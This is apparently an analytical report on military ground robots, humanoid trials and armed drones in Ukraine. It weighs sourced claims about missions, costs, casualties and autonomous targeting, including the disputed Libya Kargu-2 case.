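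A destroyed humanoid is expensive to replace. Militarnyi's *Ukraine Testing Shows Limited Suitability of Phantom MK-1 Humanoid Robots* puts the price of a Phantom MK-1 at about $150,000. Euromaidan Press reports that Ukrainian forces had received 1,028 ground robots through one state marketplace by mid-2026 for $11.7 million, or about $11,400 each. One Phantom therefore costs about as much as 13 of those ground robots.

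Robots still need people to repair them. Swapping a motor in a dugout takes fine, improvised handwork, which robots do worst. An army of robots therefore needs mechanics close enough to reach the broken ones, or it has to discard many of them, though at $11,400 each it can afford to discard some.

### Humanoids in military trials

Foundation Future Industries, a San Francisco startup founded in 2024, makes the Phantom. It sent two of the robots to Ukraine in February 2026, initially to support reconnaissance near the front, according to *Rise of the AI soldiers* (2026), an article in The Independent (Uganda) largely reprinted from Time. The company's chief executive, Sankaet Pathak, later told CNBC that the trials had proved the robots could pick up supplies in places where soldiers would be in danger. Each robot can carry about 20 kilograms. They aren't waterproof, and their batteries run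 down too fast for large-scale use.

InternetUA's November report, *Випробування в Україні допомогли вдосконалити робота Phantom MK2* (2026), describes the trials as non-combat logistics and reconnaissance. The armed Phantoms appeared at the company's headquarters, where one held a revolver, a pistol, a shotgun and a replica rifle for Time's reporters. Phantoms collapsed more than once during that visit. Holding a gun is much easier than hitting a target in the rain under fire.

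The claim of success in Ukraine comes from Foundation, a company that wants contracts. By July Ukraine's defence ministry had not officially commented on the trials, according to Главком's *Україна запустила розробку роботів-гуманоїдів для війська*. Foundation had earlier suggested it had close ties to General Motors, which General Motors denied. Its next model was due in April 2026, but in November the company was planning early production for the start of 2027 and had recently paid salaries late. Foundation says the new Phantom carries 91 kilograms, withstands rain and dust, and has software that can learn a task from 60 demonstrations, though that figure doesn't show how often the robot then succeeds.

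The trials showed that the robots needed stronger joints, longer running times and the ability to get up by themselves after a fall. These findings are believable because they are unflattering. Pathak still said in May 2026 that he aimed to have robots with the US military, and at the front if necessary, within 12 to 18 months.

In July 2026, Ukraine announced a grant competition to develop its own military humanoids. In Censor.NET's *Ukraine to fund development of humanoid robots to help Armed Forces*, defence minister Mykhailo Fedorov says he wants technology to help hold the first line, where drones make every soldier's work dangerous. Andrii Hrytseniuk, who heads Brave1, the state agency running the competition, expects simple robots first and more complex ones later.

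The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Brave1 launches new grants for defense technology projects* describes planned funding of just over 100 million hryvnias, about $2.4 million, for humanoids, laser air defence, radars and other projects. The full amount would buy only 16 Phantom robots. This is a small investment in a technology that may prove useful later, and weak evidence that Ukraine expects humanoid infantry soon.

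The US Army's contest was also at an early stage. It drew 103 applications and tested finalists on small-unit tasks such as guarding checkpoints, clearing obstacles and putting out fires. Of the five winners, only IHMC focused on a complete robot, and its team worked mainly on making it move independently and respond to commands. The other four presented batteries, sensors or software.

### What more capable AI would change

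Ground robots need operators because they have trouble finding a route, recognising what is in front of the camera, and carrying on sensibly after the link to the operator fails. These are mainly software problems. If better AI solves them, an army could update thousands of robots already in the field within days, provided their computers are powerful enough.

Better software can make a battery's charge last longer by choosing easier routes or resting the motors, but it can't increase the battery's capacity. Nor can it make a stripped gear work or give a two-jaw gripper a fingertip's sense of touch. Those improvements require new parts, which somebody has to design, test until they break, and then manufacture. AI might speed up the design, but a joint that must survive a month of mud still has to be physically tested in it.

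Better software can make up for some limits in a robot's hardware. Agility Robotics used to put fibreglass springs in its walking robots to store energy with each step. A reader who seems to work for the company told Brooks that its software can now make the motors imitate springs, so the robots no longer need real ones. Better control might also reduce falls and let crude hands do more than their designers expected.

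An army can also choose machines that avoid the hardware limits. An armed robot on tracks needs no fingers and few joints, and it can wait for hours with its motors off. With good enough software, it could guard a road or attack a trench long before anyone builds a dependable humanoid soldier. The army would still need people to search cellars, treat the wounded and repair the robots.

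## The combat record of ground robots in Ukraine

Ukrainian units have used ground robots to storm trenches, guard positions, clear mines and bring back the wounded. The war provides the best evidence of what these robots can do under fire, but most of it comes from the units themselves, which choose the videos they release.

### Attacks without infantry

In December 2024 Khartiia, a formation of Ukraine's National Guard, attacked Russian positions near Lyptsi, a village north of Kharkiv, without sending infantry. *Ukraine's Ground Robots and the Economics of Survival* (Bidochko, 2026) describes a Khartiia operation in late 2024 as Ukraine's first fully robotic operation with ground drones. Dozens of ground robots and FPV drones took part at Lyptsi, and *Robotic Ground Combat and Future War* (Ryan, 2026) lists surveillance, mine clearing and machine-gun fire among the robots' tasks. People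 steered the ground robots by remote control, according to a CSIS report summarised in The Decoder's *Ukraine captures a Russian position using only drones and ground robots* (2026). Because the machines needed human operators, the attack probably involved dozens of people as well.

The best-known attack came in the summer of 2025, in the Kharkiv region. After Ukrainian soldiers died trying to storm a Russian trench, Mykola Zinkevych, a junior lieutenant in the Third Army Corps, sent small wheeled robots instead, each carrying 30 kilograms of explosives. An aerial drone dropped a bomb to help clear the way. One robot drove in and blew itself up while the others stayed back. Two Russian soldiers then raised a cardboard sign offering to surrender, climbed out and walked to the Ukrainian lines. Deccan Herald's *Killer robots* reports that a video shows the assault and identifies it as the attack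 behind Zelensky's announcement of April 2026.

If that is right, Zelensky announced the capture more than half a year after it happened. Newsmax's *Zelenskyy* (2026) reports that nobody could independently verify his claim. Experts told The Moscow Times (*Zelensky Says Kyiv Seized a Russian Position With Drones and Robots*, 2026) that the statement was mainly a public-relations move. Zelensky was about to meet European leaders and hoped to sell Ukrainian machines abroad. None of this makes the surrender less real, but it involved two men who were willing to give up.

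Khartiia attacked a school in Kupiansk with ground robots in late February 2026. Russian soldiers were using the school to store ammunition and run a drone team, and they had hung nets over every window to keep exploding drones out. Lieutenant Andrii Kopach, who commands a company of ground robots, sent his machines through a snowstorm at night, with operators working from a city far from the front. One robot fired thermobaric rockets, which are especially deadly in closed spaces, and forced the Russians back from the windows. Two others then drove up to or into the building and exploded, setting off the ammunition. Kopach told Deccan Herald that the school collapsed on at least nine soldiers and that an aerial drone killed another who had crawled out.

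Khartiia announced afterwards that its units could now enter the cleared area, according to Gwara Media's *No soldiers were on battlefield*. The robots had knocked down the school instead of searching it. An attacker can't do that if it needs the building or if civilians are sheltering inside.

In July 2026 the 33rd Separate Assault Regiment attacked Russian positions in the Zaporizhzhia region. Antena 3's *Imagini în premieră* reports that the regiment used two ground robots armed with heavy machine guns, along with FPV and reconnaissance drones. The commander of its drone battalion said all the ground robots came back. In intercepted radio messages, the Russians reported machine-gun fire without realising that robots were shooting at them. Bidochko reports that a drone boat landed an armed robot on the Russian-held Kinburn Spit the same month, and that the robot fired on targets there.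 Her account relies on the brigade that carried out the landing.

Robots took part in a much larger operation, Operation Vivaldi, around Lyman in the northern Donetsk region between March and October 2026. The Third Army Corps used heavy bomber drones to drop armed robots more than 10 kilometres behind Russian lines, according to London Business News' *Ukraine creates 'total panic' with killer robots deep behind enemy lines*. Zinkevych said Russian commanders refused to believe the first reports. The corps also jammed Russian drones, struck supply depots and sent infantry in behind the robots. Its commander, Andriy Biletskyi, says it regained 277 square kilometres. Ryan describes the robots as part of a combined force that supported the infantry, so the operation is evidence that robots can help an offensive, but it is unclear how much ground the corps would have regained without them.

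About two weeks after Vivaldi ended, at least 28 robots headed for Russian positions in the same area. Eighteen carried pairs of grenade launchers, two carried automatic grenade launchers and eight carried explosive charges. Russian drones apparently spotted them early and stopped the attack. *Ukraine just sent 28 armed robots at Russian lines with zero soldiers* (Axe, 2026) calls it the largest confirmed attack by ground robots in the war, but Defence24's *28 robots for an assault?* (2026) notes that the Ukrainian command had not confirmed the attack by 6 November. The video of the attack came from the Russian side and does not make clear whether any robot got close enough to attack.

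Axe argues that Ukraine is building robots so quickly that the next 28 might get through. Few people would have heard that the first 28 failed without the Russian video. Ukrainian units may well have had other failures that nobody published, so it is impossible to calculate a success rate from the attacks reported in the press. *Robots replace infantry*, a Censor.NET summary of an article in The Independent, reports more than 100 robot-led offensive operations over a few months, but not how many failed.

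### Forty-five days with a machine gun

An attack may last only a few hours, so it reveals little about whether robots can hold ground. In late 2025, the Third Army Corps reportedly left a single remotely operated robot, armed with a machine gun, at a front-line position for 45 days. It needed maintenance and reloading every 48 hours. Kirichenko (2026), in *Ukraine’s robot army will be crucial in 2026*, attributes the claim to army officials and quotes Zinkevych, who said that only the robot was at the position.

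The claim is plausible, since a parked robot needs little energy and a machine gun can cover a road without anyone nearby. But it matters how often and in what strength the Russians attacked, and the officer vouching for the robot's success also commanded the summer assault and promoted the robots in Operation Vivaldi. Jorge Rivero, a retired US Marine who drove bomb-disposal robots in Afghanistan, writes for the Modern War Institute that the robot shielded Ukrainian infantry from repeated attacks. If he is right, soldiers were still close enough to need its protection.

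The robot also lasted unusually long. Deccan Herald reports that most ground robots last about 24 hours before their batteries run out or the Russians find and destroy them. After machines clear a trench, soldiers have to go in to hold it, or at least to change the robots' batteries.

### The people behind one robot

Suppose a unit wants to hold one position for a week with a similar robot. The robot needs service every 48 hours, so technicians have to service it three or four times. The other numbers below are assumptions.

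| Job | How the unit covers it | People |
|---|---|---|
| Watching and firing | One operator on duty at all times, in eight-hour shifts | 3 |
| Flying a drone overhead | The same shifts, because the robot's own camera sits close to the ground | 3 |
| Repairing and reloading | Two technicians for all the services | 2 |
| Supply and recovery | Two people to drive another robot out with ammunition or tow back a broken one | 2 |
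| **Total** | | **10** |

Even this total is a little low, because each person on shifts would work 56 hours a week without a day off. The position would also be empty whenever the robot went back for service, unless the unit had a second robot.

Three soldiers in a dugout could take turns keeping watch all week, though they would also need supplies and drone cover. On these assumptions, the robot doesn't reduce the number of people needed, but it does move all ten of them out of the most dangerous place.

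Neighbouring robots would need fewer people each if they shared staff. Four robots would still need 12 people to watch and fire, but one drone crew, one pair of technicians and one recovery pair might serve them all. That makes 19 people, or nearly five for each position. If software monitored the cameras and alerted a person only when something moved, one operator at a time might handle all four robots, as long as the Russians didn't attack them all at once. The total would then fall to 10, or 2.5 for each position.

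The number of people needed for repairs is harder to reduce. Rivero reports that Ukrainian brigades put workshops of 10 to 12 people inside their drone battalions to fix breakdowns, make parts and change the robots' radio frequencies when the Russians find a new way to jam them. A Lithuanian organisation has developed a repair vehicle that costs about $36,000 and carries two technicians, a 3D printer and welding equipment. Rivero warns that a unit without repair crews near the front soon runs out of robots, because mud and mines make ground robots wear out faster than aerial drones do.

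Ukraine has started to reduce how much of the driving human operators do. In November 2026, soldiers of Khartiia's Lava regiment reported that a robot had covered nearly 20 kilometres on a combat mission without an operator intervening. They had scanned the route with a laser beforehand and built a three-dimensional model of it, according to UA.News' *Ukraine Conducts First Combat Mission Using an AI-Powered Ground Robot* (2026). The soldiers called this a world first. Tencore, a Ukrainian robot maker, made a similar claim about an August mission with the Achilles brigade, on a route planned to take 17 hours. Tencore was still developing robots that could drive with no operator, radio link or satellite navigation. On a familiar supply route, software like this could free the operator to look out for mines and drones. It doesn't choose targets, and driving a route scanned in advance is much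 easier than crossing unknown ground behind an enemy trench.

### Mostly supply runs

Armed robots are a small part of Ukraine's ground robot fleet. The Third Assault Brigade, part of Biletskyi's corps, has a battalion for ground robots, but about 95% of its robot tasks are logistics or evacuation and only 2% are combat. Bidochko reports that the brigade's robots delivered 30 tons of supplies in January 2025, and a year later they were delivering 300 tons a month.

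Ukraine's defence ministry counts such missions in DELTA, the army's shared digital map of the battlefield. The figures for January to August come from the ministry's *Robots at work* (2026), and the two earlier figures come from Kabachynskyi's *Ukraine’s Robot Army Is Now Running 7,000 Missions a Month* (2026).

| Month | Ground robot missions | Average per day |
|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | 2,931 | 98 |
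| December 2025 | 5,251 | 169 |
| January 2026 | 7,511 | 242 |
| February | 7,960 | 284 |
| March | 9,072 | 293 |
| April | 11,028 | 368 |
| May | 14,059 | 454 |
| June | 16,664 | 555 |
| July | 19,940 | 643 |
| August | 25,143 | 811 |

Ukraine's ground drones completed a record 31,398 missions in October, according to ministry data reported in Kyiv Independent's *Ukraine's ground drones complete over 30,000 missions in record month* (2026). That is more than four times the January figure.

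Part of the early growth may come from better reporting. The ministry launched its system for planning and reporting these missions only in December 2025, according to ArmyInform's *DELTA expands* (2026), and 82 units joined within two weeks. Units also earn points for each verified mission and can spend them on new equipment, so they have good reason to record every mission.

UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine’s Robot Army Has Already Completed 50,000 Battlefield Missions This Year* (2026) reports that the number of units with ground robots rose from 117 in January to 230 in May. The average works out to about 64 missions per unit in January and 61 in May, so the growth in missions over that period came from more units taking part. Some of the added units were probably new to robots, but others may have already used them and only started reporting it.

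The ministry counted 24,543 missions in the first quarter, which is consistent with Zelensky's statement in April that there had been more than 22,000 in three months. His staff may also have used slightly older data. The ministry counted about 20,700 missions from December to February, so a three-month count ending partway through March would give roughly 22,000. The ministry also revises its numbers, and it later lowered its initial July count of 19,969 by 29.

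A more serious problem is that the sources disagree about what these missions were. Ukraine's Ministry of Defence called them "combat and logistical" in *Over 9,000 frontline missions in March* (2026), but its later series gives the same March figure for logistics and evacuation alone. Deccan Herald attributed all of them to robots armed with explosives, machine guns or other weapons. Its readers could easily imagine 9,000 robot attacks in a month, when most of the robots were carrying supplies such as water and ammunition.

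These trips still replace dangerous work. The last stretch to a front-line position is often too exposed for trucks, so without robots soldiers would have to carry supplies on foot. The wounded have to cross the same ground to get out. In March 2026, a robot near Pokrovsk drove about 12 kilometres each way to collect a casualty, on a mission that took 12 hours. An FPV drone hit the robot on the way and it briefly lost contact, but the wounded soldier survived. In another case, a soldier was trapped near Russian positions for 33 days. The Russians destroyed six robots sent to fetch him before a seventh brought him back.

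How common such rescues are depends on the unit. The Third Army Corps says robots carry out 90% of its front-line evacuations. An RBC-Ukraine report that cites the Lava soldiers, as relayed by UA.News, puts the robots' share of all medical evacuations at no more than 0.3%. The total behind the second figure may include every later transfer by ambulance, which would make the share tiny even if robots did much of the work at the front. The Third Army Corps may also be far ahead of other units. In either case, it would be a mistake to treat the corps's numbers as typical of Ukraine's army.

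### Prices, loads and losses

Reported prices for ground robots differ by a factor of seven. In *Are Robots Replacing Soldiers in Ukraine War?* (Zakharchenko, 2026), a Khartiia operator with the call sign Gurni says one robot costs about $7,000 with its control system. Orders through Ukraine's state marketplace averaged about $11,400 a robot, while *Robots replace infantry* gives $30,000 to $50,000. All of these prices could be right, because a simple supply cart is a very different machine from an armed robot with good cameras and a satellite terminal.

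An infantryman can carry about 20 kilograms of supplies, and a robot can carry between 200 and 600. Actual robot loads seem to be near the bottom of that range. The Third Army Corps reports 15,700 missions and about 3,300 tonnes of supplies, an average of 210 kilograms per mission. Gurni's battalion delivered 25 tons in about 80 missions, an average of a little over 300 kilograms. One robot trip can therefore replace the loads of 10 to 15 soldiers. A recent model, the Varkhan, can reportedly carry 300 kilograms up to 37 kilometres.

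*Robots replace infantry* also reports that 10 to 15% of the robots "are lost during combat operations". The article doesn't specify whether this means losses per mission, per month or over a robot's whole life. The figure might also cover only attacks, which are a small part of what robots do.

If Ukraine lost 10 to 15% of the robots it sent on each supply run, the average robot would last 7 to 10 trips. At $11,400 per robot, each trip would cost an average of $1,100 to $1,700 in lost robots, and Ukraine would have lost between 11,000 and 17,000 robots from January to August. If the percentage is instead a monthly loss for the whole fleet, each trip costs much less.

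Ukraine had contracted more than 22,000 robots in 2026 by the time DELTA had recorded 66,300 missions for the year, according to *UGVs have completed more than 66,300 missions since beginning of year* (2026). It was probably buying them both to replace heavy losses and to equip units that had no robots, but the total doesn't show how many were for each purpose.

### Russia's robots

Russia uses ground robots too, and Ukraine's defence ministry publishes how many of them Ukrainian forces hit. LB.ua's *Сили оборони уразили понад 4000 ворожих НРК від початку року* (2026) gives a total of 4,073 destroyed or disabled between January and late November 2026. Ukrainian drones filmed each hit, and specialists from the state agency Brave1 checked it. According to Fraza's *Українські військові уразили понад 4000 російських наземних роботів* (2026), the monthly number fell from 460 in January to 215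 in March, then rose to a peak of 511 in August.

The total is good evidence that Russia fields thousands of ground robots, though it could count a robot twice if Russia repaired it after Ukraine disabled it. It doesn't show how many missions Russian robots completed. The ministry says losing them disrupts supplies and forces Russia to use scarce armoured vehicles or people instead, which suggests that Russia also uses its robots largely to carry supplies. Ryan adds that Russia has turned old tanks into remote-controlled bombs.

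Each side publishes the other's losses. *Battlegroup North eliminates over 60 Ukrainian ground robotic systems near Kharkov*, from Russia's state news agency TASS, quotes a drone commander who claims that a single division destroyed more than 60 Ukrainian robots in November. He said they carried ammunition and food to hard-to-reach positions. Ukraine publishes detailed counts of its robots' completed missions but no comparable count of its losses, so nobody can check Russia's claims against a Ukrainian figure.

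### The plan to replace a third of the infantry

Biletskyi's Third Army Corps has set the most ambitious target. In April, KATC (2026) reported that Biletskyi expected robots could soon take on up to a third of forward-deployed infantry roles. By September, the corps aimed to replace around a third of its front-line troops with unmanned systems by the end of 2026, according to Mint (2026), citing Reuters. Ukraine's armed forces as a whole have not adopted this target, according to *Ukraine's ground robots are becoming a manpower strategy* (Meanwhile in Ukraine, 2026).

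Robots can replace a role without replacing troops, that is, without reducing the number of soldiers the corps needs at the front. If robots take over every supply trip that infantrymen used to make, the same infantrymen may still be in the trench.

Even meeting the one-third target would not necessarily let any soldiers leave the front, because Ukrainian units are so short of people. Livingstone (2026), in *‘We don’t have infantry’*, reports that front-line units often have only 50 to 60% of their authorised strength, and that in some sectors at most 12 fighters hold 5 to 10 kilometres of front. A unit with 300 infantry posts and 165 soldiers, for example, would still be 35 soldiers short if robots took over 100 of the posts.

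The corps says unmanned systems meet up to 80% of infantry support needs in some of its formations, and it publishes figures for missions, tonnes carried and evacuations. By these measures, robots have already taken over well more than a third of supply and evacuation work in parts of the corps. However, the figures don't show how many infantry posts are now empty because a robot guards them, which is what the target seems to promise. The clearest example of this is a single post, the 45-day position.

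Biletskyi also says that infantry now does only about 10% of the tasks it did before drones watched the battlefield constantly. This sounds like a commander's estimate, since it would be hard even to list the tasks. Much of the other 90% has gone to aerial drones rather than ground robots. The army may also still need more than 10% of its infantry, because a soldier who no longer fetches water, carries the wounded or fires at vehicles still has to stay in the dugout if nothing else can hold it. Gurni thinks nothing else can for now: "Where there is no infantry, it is not yet our territory."

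Valerii Zaluzhnyi, Ukraine's former commander-in-chief, takes a similar view. According to Kirichenko, he thinks robots have removed some soldiers from the front and reduced casualties, but that current technology can't replace people at scale. The ministry's mission counts can't show whether he is right, because they would keep rising even if robots only carried more supplies.

Even if a corps did reach the target, it would have done so in conditions that suit ground robots. The front near Lyman moved slowly enough for units to keep workshops close behind it and learn the routes, and the Ukrainians were fighting in their own country, near their factories. Rivero warns that US forces would be thousands of miles from the manufacturers and might wait weeks for spare parts. An army advancing quickly into another country would also have to move its workshops forward, and its robots would drive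 on routes that nobody had scanned.

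## Armed drones and autonomous targeting in combat

Aerial drones kill far more people in Ukraine than ground robots do. Outside estimates attribute 70 to 80% of casualties to them, and Ukrainian officials claim more. People still choose most of the targets, so the casualty figures are poor evidence of how autonomous the weapons are.

### The share of casualties

Latvia's Constitution Protection Bureau, an intelligence service, estimated in January 2026 that drones caused 70 to 80% of the deaths and injuries on both sides, according to Dagens' *Report states that one kind of weapon is responsible*. *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times, attributes about 70% of Russian casualties to drones. Neither article explains how its figure was calculated.

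Ukraine's own figures are higher. Dagens' *Even Russia now seems to acknowledge*, which draws on Ukraine's defence ministry, attributes 96% of Russian casualties in March 2026 to drones. Thomas (2026), in *Drones accounting for over 95% of strikes*, quotes a similar figure from Mykhailo Fedorov, by then a former defence minister, but his figure is a share of strikes, which can include strikes that cause no casualties. Osborne's *Ukraine Uses 80% Drones For Russian Target Strikes* cites Ukrainian officials as saying that drones accounted for 80% of the people, equipment and vehicles that Ukrainian forces destroyed in 2025. That figure combines soldiers with tanks, so it doesn't show what share of the tanks drones destroyed.

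*302,000 Russian soldiers killed or wounded by Ukrainian drones since January* (Rushton, 2026) reports the ministry's running total as of late October, with a monthly peak of almost 34,000 in March. If drones caused 96% of that month's casualties, Russia had about 35,400 casualties in March from all causes. This roughly matches the ministry's daily count, which was 1,210 on one day late that month. But all these numbers come from the same ministry, so the match doesn't independently confirm them.

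Ukraine's count may overstate drones' share of casualties. A drone films its own attack, while an artillery crew often can't see what each shell did. If the ministry counts casualties from video, as it does with Russian ground robots, it will miss more artillery casualties than drone casualties. A soldier wounded by a shell and then killed by a drone would probably also count as a drone casualty. The Latvian range is safer to use, and even at its lower end, drones are the main killer in the war.

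### Drones per hit, and how many each side builds

In January 2026 Zelensky said that drones had hit 819,737 Russian targets the year before, according to hirado.hu's *Ukrajnai háború* (2026). Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande of CSIS write that Ukraine uses hundreds of thousands of drones every month. Together these figures give a rough idea of how many drones Ukraine uses for each hit:

| Drones used per month (assumed) | Drones used per year | Drones per target hit |
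|---|---|---|
| 200,000 | 2.4 million | 2.9 |
| 300,000 | 3.6 million | 4.4 |
| 500,000 | 6 million | 7.3 |

The real number of explosive drones per hit could be lower, because the totals include reconnaissance drones and bombers that fly many missions. It could also be higher if the official count overstates the number of hits. A hit also doesn't always destroy the target.

Long-range drones do worse because they have to get past air defences for hundreds of kilometres. RUSI estimates that around 10% reach their targets, according to Militarnyi's *Around 10% of Strike Drones Reach Targets After Penetrating Russian Air Defenses*.

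An army can afford such waste only if drones are cheap and plentiful. *Game of drones* (2025), a study by the Polish think tank OSW, explains that Ukraine turned to drones because they were cheap and easy to make and could offset Russia's advantage in artillery. Using 200,000 drones a month requires a supply of at least 2.4 million a year. In 2023, by contrast, RUSI researchers estimated that Ukraine was losing about 10,000 drones a month, according to Forces News' *Ukraine losing 10,000 UAV drones*.

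Russia's total output is harder to estimate. The Latvian service reported plans for a factory in Belarus that would make up to 100,000 drones a year, equal to about two weeks of Ukraine's drone use at the lowest rate in the table. To attack cities, Russia launched about 5,300 Shahed-type long-range drones and 222 missiles in October 2025. At that rate, it would use about 64,000 Shaheds a year.

### How infantry survives

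Ukrainian drones hit more than 800,000 targets in 2025, but Russian soldiers still advanced. Russia captured 4,831 square kilometres that year, only about 0.8% of Ukraine.

*Emergent Approaches to Combined Arms Manoeuvre in Ukraine* (Watling, 2025) gives the most detailed account of how they do so. Jack Watling, a land warfare researcher at RUSI, interviewed Ukrainian brigade staffs, watched units train and fight, and reviewed footage of Russian attacks. He focused on unusually successful units. He withheld their names for security, so outsiders can't easily check his findings. His description of Russian tactics is more general.

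Russian soldiers usually move in groups of two to five. They hide from heat-sensing cameras behind thermal sheets, which they hold away from their bodies with handles. Each soldier wears a radio around his neck and hangs a torch between his legs to light his feet. A command post watches through a drone and directs the group to a hiding place near the Ukrainian line, where it waits with several days of supplies while other groups join it. When bad weather limits what Ukrainian drone operators can see, more soldiers rush through the gaps between Ukrainian units on motorbikes and buggies, and sometimes in armoured vehicles.

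The groups also serve as bait. Ukraine has to send drones to search for them, which helps Russia find and attack the drone pilots. Watling thinks Ukraine has relied on drones partly to make up for its shortage of recruits, and that the resulting thin front line makes infiltration possible. More drones would help find the intruders, but a unit with more soldiers would have fewer gaps for them to get through.

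Russian military blogger Kotenok claims that 80 to 90% of Russian losses happen before soldiers reach the front, according to Dagens' *Up to 9 out of 10 Russian soldiers killed*. He cites no source, and he wrongly concludes, as does the headline, that eight or nine soldiers in ten die on the way. If 100 soldiers set out and 30 become casualties, 27 of them on the approach, then nine-tenths of the losses happen on the way, but 73 soldiers still arrive. Other Russian bloggers estimate that soldiers survive an average of 20 to 35 minutes on certain parts of the front, according to CBS News' *Some Russian soldiers last just minutes on front lines against Ukraine's drones*. That can't be true of the whole front, or Russia could not have advanced at all.

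Ukraine's best units have the same difficulty when they attack. The officers Watling interviewed plan operations of five to ten days. They use drones and artillery to cut off a sector's supplies and wear down its defenders, but troops must still advance on the enemy at close range, clear the ground and hold it. In April 2026 the defence ministry announced "drone assault units" that combine aerial drones, ground robots and infantry, according to Asia Times.

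### Fewer soldiers forward, more crews behind

The danger has thinned out the front on both sides. Units now put two or three soldiers in each of many small underground shelters, according to *Reuters раскрыло новую тактику ВСУ в "зоне смерти", где господствуют дроны* (2026), the Russian state newspaper Российская газета's summary of a Reuters report. A Ukrainian drone officer told Reuters that infantry mostly observes and avoids fighting, because shooting would reveal its position. Drone crews do the killing, some from close to the front and others from much farther back.

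Bondar and Mande count three to six people in the crew needed to hit a target with a single FPV drone: a pilot for each drone in the mission, someone watching the sensors, an engineer who prepares the explosive, and a commander who decides whether to attack. If a crew of four covers three shelters around the clock in two shifts, it takes eight people to support six to nine infantry, not counting those who repair drones or deliver batteries.

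Robert Brovdi, who commands Ukraine's Unmanned Systems Forces, says his units make up 2% of the armed forces and cause more than a third of Russian losses. Estimates for all drone units are higher because many other crews belong to ordinary brigades. Brovdi's crews could not get these results without infantry, because Russian soldiers are exposed when they cross open ground to attack a line that infantry still holds.

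Drone crews also face danger well behind that line. Ukrainian officers told Watling that the zone where troops are in contact is usually about 15 kilometres across, and that the area from which drones and artillery can affect it extends about 30 kilometres farther. Russia searches that area for pilots, radars and jammers. It aims to push the crews back so that their drones cover less of the front.

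Drones also target supply trucks. The Institute for the Study of War, an American think tank, counted 41 Ukrainian mid-range drone strikes in January 2026, 61 in February and 115 in March, and judged that they had slowed Russia's advance. Russia had done the same a year earlier. The institute's *Russian Drone Innovations Are Likely Achieving Effects of Battlefield Air Interdiction* cites a Ukrainian official who said in 2025 that Russian drones controlled every road into three towns in Donetsk, and that this made it hard to get food and medical aid to civilians there. A force can therefore use remotely controlled drones to endanger a town's population without entering the town.

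### Jamming and terminal guidance

An FPV pilot is most likely to lose the link as the drone nears its target. A jammer often sits on or near the target, so its signal gets stronger as the drone approaches. In open air, the signal's strength rises with the inverse square of the distance, making it 100 times as strong at 50 metres as at 500. The drone is also descending, so trees or buildings begin to block the pilot's signal.

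Terminal guidance lets the drone finish the attack without the link. In general terms, it works like this:

1. The pilot flies close enough to see the target and marks it on the screen.
2. The software stores what that part of the picture looks like.
3. In each new frame from the camera, it searches for the closest match.
4. It steers the drone towards the match and repeats the process until impact.

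The software can lose the target behind smoke or a tree, or switch to a similar vehicle parked nearby. It also can't judge whether the pilot chose the right target. If a wounded soldier raises his hands during the last few seconds, only the pilot can call off the attack, and only if the link still works.

Many of the Russian drones that attacked the roads into the Donetsk towns avoided jamming by using fibre-optic cable, but each still needed a pilot. Terminal guidance doesn't help if wide-area jamming cuts a drone's radio link before the pilot has seen a target. The drone then has to find a target itself or return. Jamming therefore gives armies a reason to move from terminal guidance to autonomous weapons, even if they would rather keep a person in charge.

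Bondar and Mande report that software for recognising targets and helping with navigation is already routine in Ukraine. A drone that can recognise a truck and steer itself into it has most of what it needs to attack trucks without a pilot, but it would still need to avoid hitting ambulances.

### The disputed case in Libya

The best-known claim that an autonomous weapon attacked people comes from Libya's civil war. In 2020, forces allied with the government in Tripoli drove back General Khalifa Haftar's troops. A United Nations Panel of Experts reported in March 2021 that drones or "lethal autonomous weapons systems such as the STM Kargu-2" then "hunted down and remotely engaged" retreating soldiers and supply convoys. The Kargu-2 is a small Turkish quadcopter that explodes on its target. The ICRC's *Libya, The Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* reproduces the passage.

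Newspapers treated it as the first time a robot had hunted people on its own. The panel's wording is much less definite:

- It wrote "or", so the attacks may have come from ordinary remotely piloted drones.
- "Remotely engaged" could mean that a person was steering.
- It wrote that the weapons "were programmed to attack targets" without a data link. This describes what they could do, and not necessarily what they did that day. As KPBS (2021) reports, an operator can also fly the Kargu-2 by hand.
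- It did not state that a Kargu-2 killed anyone.

The panel added that Haftar's forces suffered "significant casualties" while drones and autonomous weapons harassed them. Axios' *The age of killer robots may have already begun* (2021) infers from this that people probably died. They may well have, but the panel's passage doesn't distinguish the Kargu-2's victims from those of other drones. The Lieber Institute's *The Kargu-2 Autonomous Attack Drone* (2021), from the law-of-war centre at the US military academy, calls the episode a "possible use".

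Investigators may learn from a recovered drone that its software could select targets, but to establish that it did so in a particular attack, they would also need its settings, its flight records, or testimony from someone who launched it. Video of the attack wouldn't help much, since a drone diving at a truck looks the same whether a person or the software chose the truck.

### Autonomous targeting since 2025

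The strongest candidate from Ukraine is Russia's V2U, an attack drone that Bondar and Mande call fully autonomous. They also write that nobody has fielded "true end-to-end edge autonomy", and that Russia has come closest. They use that phrase for a drone that, once someone gives it a goal, can plan a route, navigate without GPS, find and identify a target, and decide how to strike, all on board. The two statements are compatible if the second sets a stricter test. The V2U could fail that test and still count as autonomous under the Pentagon's definition. Bondar and Mande don't describe a particular attack in which a V2U chose its own target, so their paper is better evidence that Russia has fielded the capability than of how often Russia uses it.

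In June 2026, Ukraine's Third Army Corps unveiled a robotic air-defence gun that can detect, track and fire at aerial targets by itself, according to Asia Times. A representative of the state agency Brave1 said that ground robots with AI were already shooting at Shahed drones. Autonomous weapons are easiest to accept when they shoot down other machines, because nobody is aboard the target and it may be moving too fast for a person to respond. Success against drones is little evidence that software can tell soldiers from civilians.

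In Founders Pledge's *What happens when war gets automated?*, Matt Lerner writes that "slaughterbots", a popular name for small drones that hunt people autonomously, are now a regular feature of Ukraine's battlefields. Lerner is research director of the charity, which advises donors and funds efforts to reduce the risks of military AI. He also mentions early reports of a Ukrainian drone that locks onto soldiers' faces and then fires. But he identifies no unit, date or attack, and if a pilot picks the person first, the drone is only using terminal guidance.

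Autonomous attacks on people may therefore already be happening in Ukraine without clear public evidence, and neither army has much to gain from announcing them. The evidence suggests that such attacks are not common, however, because the typical strike that Bondar and Mande describe still has a pilot and a commander who decides to attack.

### New commands for unmanned warfare

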